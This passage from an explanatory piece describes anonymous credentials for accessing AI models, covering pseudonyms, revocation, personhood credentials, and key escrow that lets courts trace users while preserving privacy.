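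Ines has the same pseudonym each time she returns, so the developer can limit her use or ban her. Another developer sees a different pseudonym, so the two developers can't tell from the credential that they share a customer. Even if the issuer and the developer compare their files, they can't match p to Ines, because neither has k.

If Ines loses her phone or her job, the issuer revokes the credential:

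1. It adds v to the public list and signs the new version.
2. The next time anyone tries to use the credential, the phone can't prove that v is missing from the list, and the developer refuses access.
3. The developer never saw v, so the list doesn't reveal which past sessions were hers.

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a version for the general public in 2024, called a personhood credential. Each person can get only one from a given issuer, so someone a developer has banned can't simply return under a new pseudonym. That would help against networks of false accounts, since 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 real people. But some people would rent theirs out. At $50 each, 24,000 credentials would cost $1.2 million, which an AI company could afford.

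A credential could also have proved American citizenship to Anthropic in June 2026 without revealing names, if enough people had already held one. But its protection depends on the size of the group and on what else the user reveals. If only 40 people have approval for research on a certain virus, a developer may guess which of them is asking. A payment card or a home network address can also identify the user.

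### Tracing an anonymous user

Suppose a developer finds that a user it knows only by a pseudonym has used its model to attack a hospital. The developer can ban the pseudonym, but the issuer of the user's credential can't revoke it elsewhere because the issuer doesn't know whose credential it is. Police with a warrant get the pseudonym and a list of requests. If the content of the requests, the payment and the network address don't reveal who the user is, the police can't trace the user any further.

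The design can't both guarantee that nobody can link p to Ines and let the police do so. A stricter version would give Ines a new pseudonym for every session, which would protect her better because the developer could no longer build a history of her questions. But it would also hide an attack she spread over many sessions.

Escrow is the usual compromise. Each time Ines presents her credential, her phone also encrypts v so that only an escrow agent can read it, and proves that it encrypted the right number. The developer stores the encrypted number with her requests. If a court approves, the agent decrypts it and the issuer looks up her name.

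With escrow, Ines's privacy depends on the agent's honesty and security as well as on mathematics. Anyone who steals the agent's key and the logs can decrypt the revocation numbers from all past sessions, which the issuer's files link to names. A government could also change the rules later and identify people who relied on the old ones.

Splitting the key among several agents makes theft harder. If three of five agents must cooperate to use the key, and each has a 2% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance that thieves get at least three shares that year is about 1 in 13,000, provided the break-ins are independent. That condition fails if all five agents answer to the same government, which can order them to cooperate.

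Escrow can add or remove privacy, depending on what it replaces. Users of a vetted cybersecurity programme already give the developer their names, so escrow would hide their identity until a court asked for it. Someone who now signs up for a chatbot with only an email address would become easier to trace.
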